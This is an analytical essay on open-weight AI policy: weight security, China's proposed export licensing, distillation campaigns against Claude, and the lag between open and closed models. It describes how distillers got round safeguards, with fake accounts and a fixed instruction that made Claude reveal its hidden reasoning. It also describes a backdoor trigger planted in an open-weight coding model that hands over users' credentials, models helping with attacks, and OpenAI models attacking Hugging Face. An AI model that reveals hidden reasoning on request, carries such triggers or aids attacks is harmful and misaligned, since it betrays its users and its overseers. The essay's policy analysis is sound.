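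A company's commercial position may do more than the danger of its models to explain whether it publishes their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies, which were close behind the leaders, gained trust and users around the world by publishing their weights, but gave up some revenue. A company with the best model has more to lose by giving it away. If commercial position is the main reason, a Chinese developer that took the lead might also stop publishing the weights of its best models.

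### Caution among the publishers

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro with less hacking ability than it could have had. The company said it had removed hacking material from the model's training data and practice tasks while keeping its general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

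Leaving a skill out of an open-weight model is a better safeguard than training the model to refuse, because users can easily remove refusals but would have to train the model to add a missing skill. K3.1 Pro still hacked better than the model it replaced, so the most capable free hacking tool may have improved even though its developer tried to be careful.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because that frontier includes closed models, this rule would still allow Moonshot to release a free model that matched Mythos 5 at hacking, giving everyone an ability that Anthropic allows only vetted users.

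The Chinese government may also restrict publication. On 16 October two ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of large models. According to ChinaTalk, the rule would apply to any model that used at least 10^26 calculations in training, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, though no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the threshold for calculations.

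China's proposed export rule could have little effect on open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the rule would exempt technology that is already public and give open-source exports simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish before the rule is final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the public consultation closed on 15 November, and Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights ten days before that.

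China's commerce ministry justified the proposal by citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Both motives are consistent with a speech in which President Xi Jinping called for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) had noticed both calls in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting free models keep flowing while making clear that it can stop them.

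### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets others copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that companies in China were doing this to leading US models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, describes how the campaigns worked. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there bought access through intermediaries that opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. They particularly wanted the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer, because a new model trained on it learns how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Anthropic normally hides the full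 reasoning, but Alibaba added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the results to train its Qwen models.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
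| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as those of their own models.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability they gained. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. But *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot who said that better protection against distillation had slowed both companies. If distillation had contributed little, blocking it would not have caused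 much delay.

Distillation weakens safeguards too. Anthropic says the measures that keep Claude from helping criminals don't carry over to a model distilled from it. Its research found that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, because it had learned to reason better in general.

A company can make its models harder to distil, but its rivals' defences matter too. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect hacking solutions from Claude Fable 5. It gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it considered less well protected. GLM-5.3 then became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. This is consistent with the collected answers having made the difference, but doesn't prove it.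 According to The Business Times, Moonshot has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because it found OpenAI's and Anthropic's harder to copy.

Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Restricting access to a model therefore protects it in a way that guarding its weights can't. But the company also gives up sales, so it has less reason to restrict access for long.

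The lag therefore depends partly on how well the closed companies protect their models, and it could lengthen. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. The report says Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

### What a four-month lead is worth to a thief

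If a free model will match a closed one in four months, stealing the closed one gives a thief a lead of about four months. Suppose criminals with a stolen model could do $3 billion more damage a year than they could with free models. If they steal it on the day of its release, the theft adds about $1 billion of damage before the free equivalent arrives. If they steal it three months later, the theft adds only $250 million. Because some of the damage will happen anyway, a company that weighs the cost of security against expected losses can justify spending less.

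A short lag also leaves companies little time to upgrade security. Reaching SL3 takes six to 12 months. If a company starts a 12-month upgrade when its model becomes dangerous, it will finish eight months after an open-weight model has caught up. The upgrade would come too late to help with this model, though it would still protect later ones.

The lead can still be valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic's partners would have lost that time if criminals had stolen Mythos Preview at its release. Some harms also require only one success. A group that makes a biological weapon during the four months will be just as dangerous after everyone else can use an equally capable model.

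Stealing a model for a four-month lead could matter to a rival state if models are speeding up AI research, because the state could use the time to build something better. If it stays in the company's network, it can copy each new model as it appears and remain ahead of open-weight models indefinitely.

The estimate fails in several other ways:

- Researchers count the lag from a closed model's release, but a thief can steal it earlier. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a theft at the start of that period gives a lead of seven months.
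- An average score can hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. None of the lag estimates above is for biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.
- A free equivalent may never come. If publishers remove dangerous material from their training data, or governments forbid publication, a stolen model could remain the only source of an ability for years.
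- Theft can itself shorten the lag. Someone with stolen weights can distil the model without limits, read all its reasoning and publish what he makes from it.

Defending light security by pointing to free models has a serious problem. Free models lag closed ones by so little partly because outsiders can already extract so much from the closed models. Weaker security would therefore make the free models better, and those better models would then seem to justify the weaker security.

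### Does openness make people safer?

In December 2023 the venture capitalist Martin Casado told a US Senate forum that open publication improves security. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) compares open publication to peer review, in which thousands of people search for flaws that might stay hidden in a closed product. Openness does help research, and AISI says that some safety work, including its own, needs access to a model's weights.

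But a model's weights are much harder to inspect than ordinary software, because a programmer can find a mistake by reading code but can learn little from reading billions of numbers. Experiments from 2026 are strong evidence against Casado's claim that recent advances had solved this problem. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how researchers used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a trigger in one of Alibaba's small open-weight models. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a programming assistant, the model handed over the user's credentials. The researchers thought that almost none of the tools companies run would detect this.

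An open-weight developer can't repair such a fault in every copy of its model, because it doesn't control the copies. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to use cryptographic signatures to check that the file they download is the one the developer published. This detects later tampering, but not a fault that was already there when the file was published.

A better argument for open-weight models is that defenders can use them too. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). An open-weight model runs on the defender's own machines, so no sensitive data has to leave them, and the provider can't withdraw it during an emergency. It is also often cheap. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with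 DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hospital or a small charity that Anthropic would never have chosen as a partner can use an open-weight model to search its own software for flaws.

Attackers pay the same prices as defenders. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox patches into working attacks for about $1,000 for each of six releases. Mozilla publishes its patches before users receive them in an update, and the model used each patch to work out how to exploit the flaw in browsers that hadn't been updated. The defenders had done nothing wrong, but they had not delivered the patches fast enough. Free models will probably help organisations that can update their software quickly and harm those that can't.

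An open-weight model's own safeguards won't do much to separate the two either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped testers with attacks without objecting. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, so AISI asked again.

The argument about power doesn't depend on such details. Casado feared that a few large companies would decide what AI may say and do, and would use safety rules to keep out competitors. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open-weight models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. These are good reasons to want capable free models, but less convincing reasons to publish the most capable model, since a free model a few months or a year behind still gives people an alternative to the large companies.

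The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise along these lines. American companies would publish capable models on a regular schedule once independent evaluators had judged the risk acceptable. In return, the companies could cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow.

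Defenders of publication also argue that one more open-weight model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. This is right for a model that only equals them, but the argument is weaker for one that is slightly better, because small improvements add up. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-R1 scored 142 in May 2025. Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 followed over the next eleven months, and none scored more than four points above the one before. Each developer could truthfully have said that its own release made little difference, but together the releases raised the score by more than nine points, more than the average gap between open and closed models.

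Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A company that discovers a danger in its closed model can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model, but AISI notes that an open-weight developer loses all these options when it releases the weights. A ban on using the weights wouldn't bring them back either. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3* argues that an American ban on Chinese models would only disadvantage American researchers while everyone else kept using them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right points. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

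The case for releasing weights is therefore strong for models clearly below a dangerous level of capability, where mistakes do little harm and the benefits are large. It is weakest for the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because its developer can't know what people will do with it and can't withdraw it once it is released.

### Is publication weak security?

A company that publishes its weights has given everyone the right to use them, so the release isn't a security failure. Open-weight models therefore don't refute the prediction that companies will protect their secrets better as AI improves.

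But people want security in order to keep dangerous abilities away from those who would misuse them, and for that purpose it makes little difference whether a criminal stole a model or downloaded it. Publication can even be worse than theft by a state, because a state would probably keep its copy to itself. Anyone who excuses weak protection today by promising that dangerous models will be kept from people who would misuse them is making a claim about every developer, and most companies that publish their best models have made no such promise.

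A developer that publishes its weights still needs to secure them until they are released. Moonshot built a version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking and chose not to release it, which protects people only if nobody steals that version. But a company that plans to give its weights away has little commercial reason to pay for guarding them.
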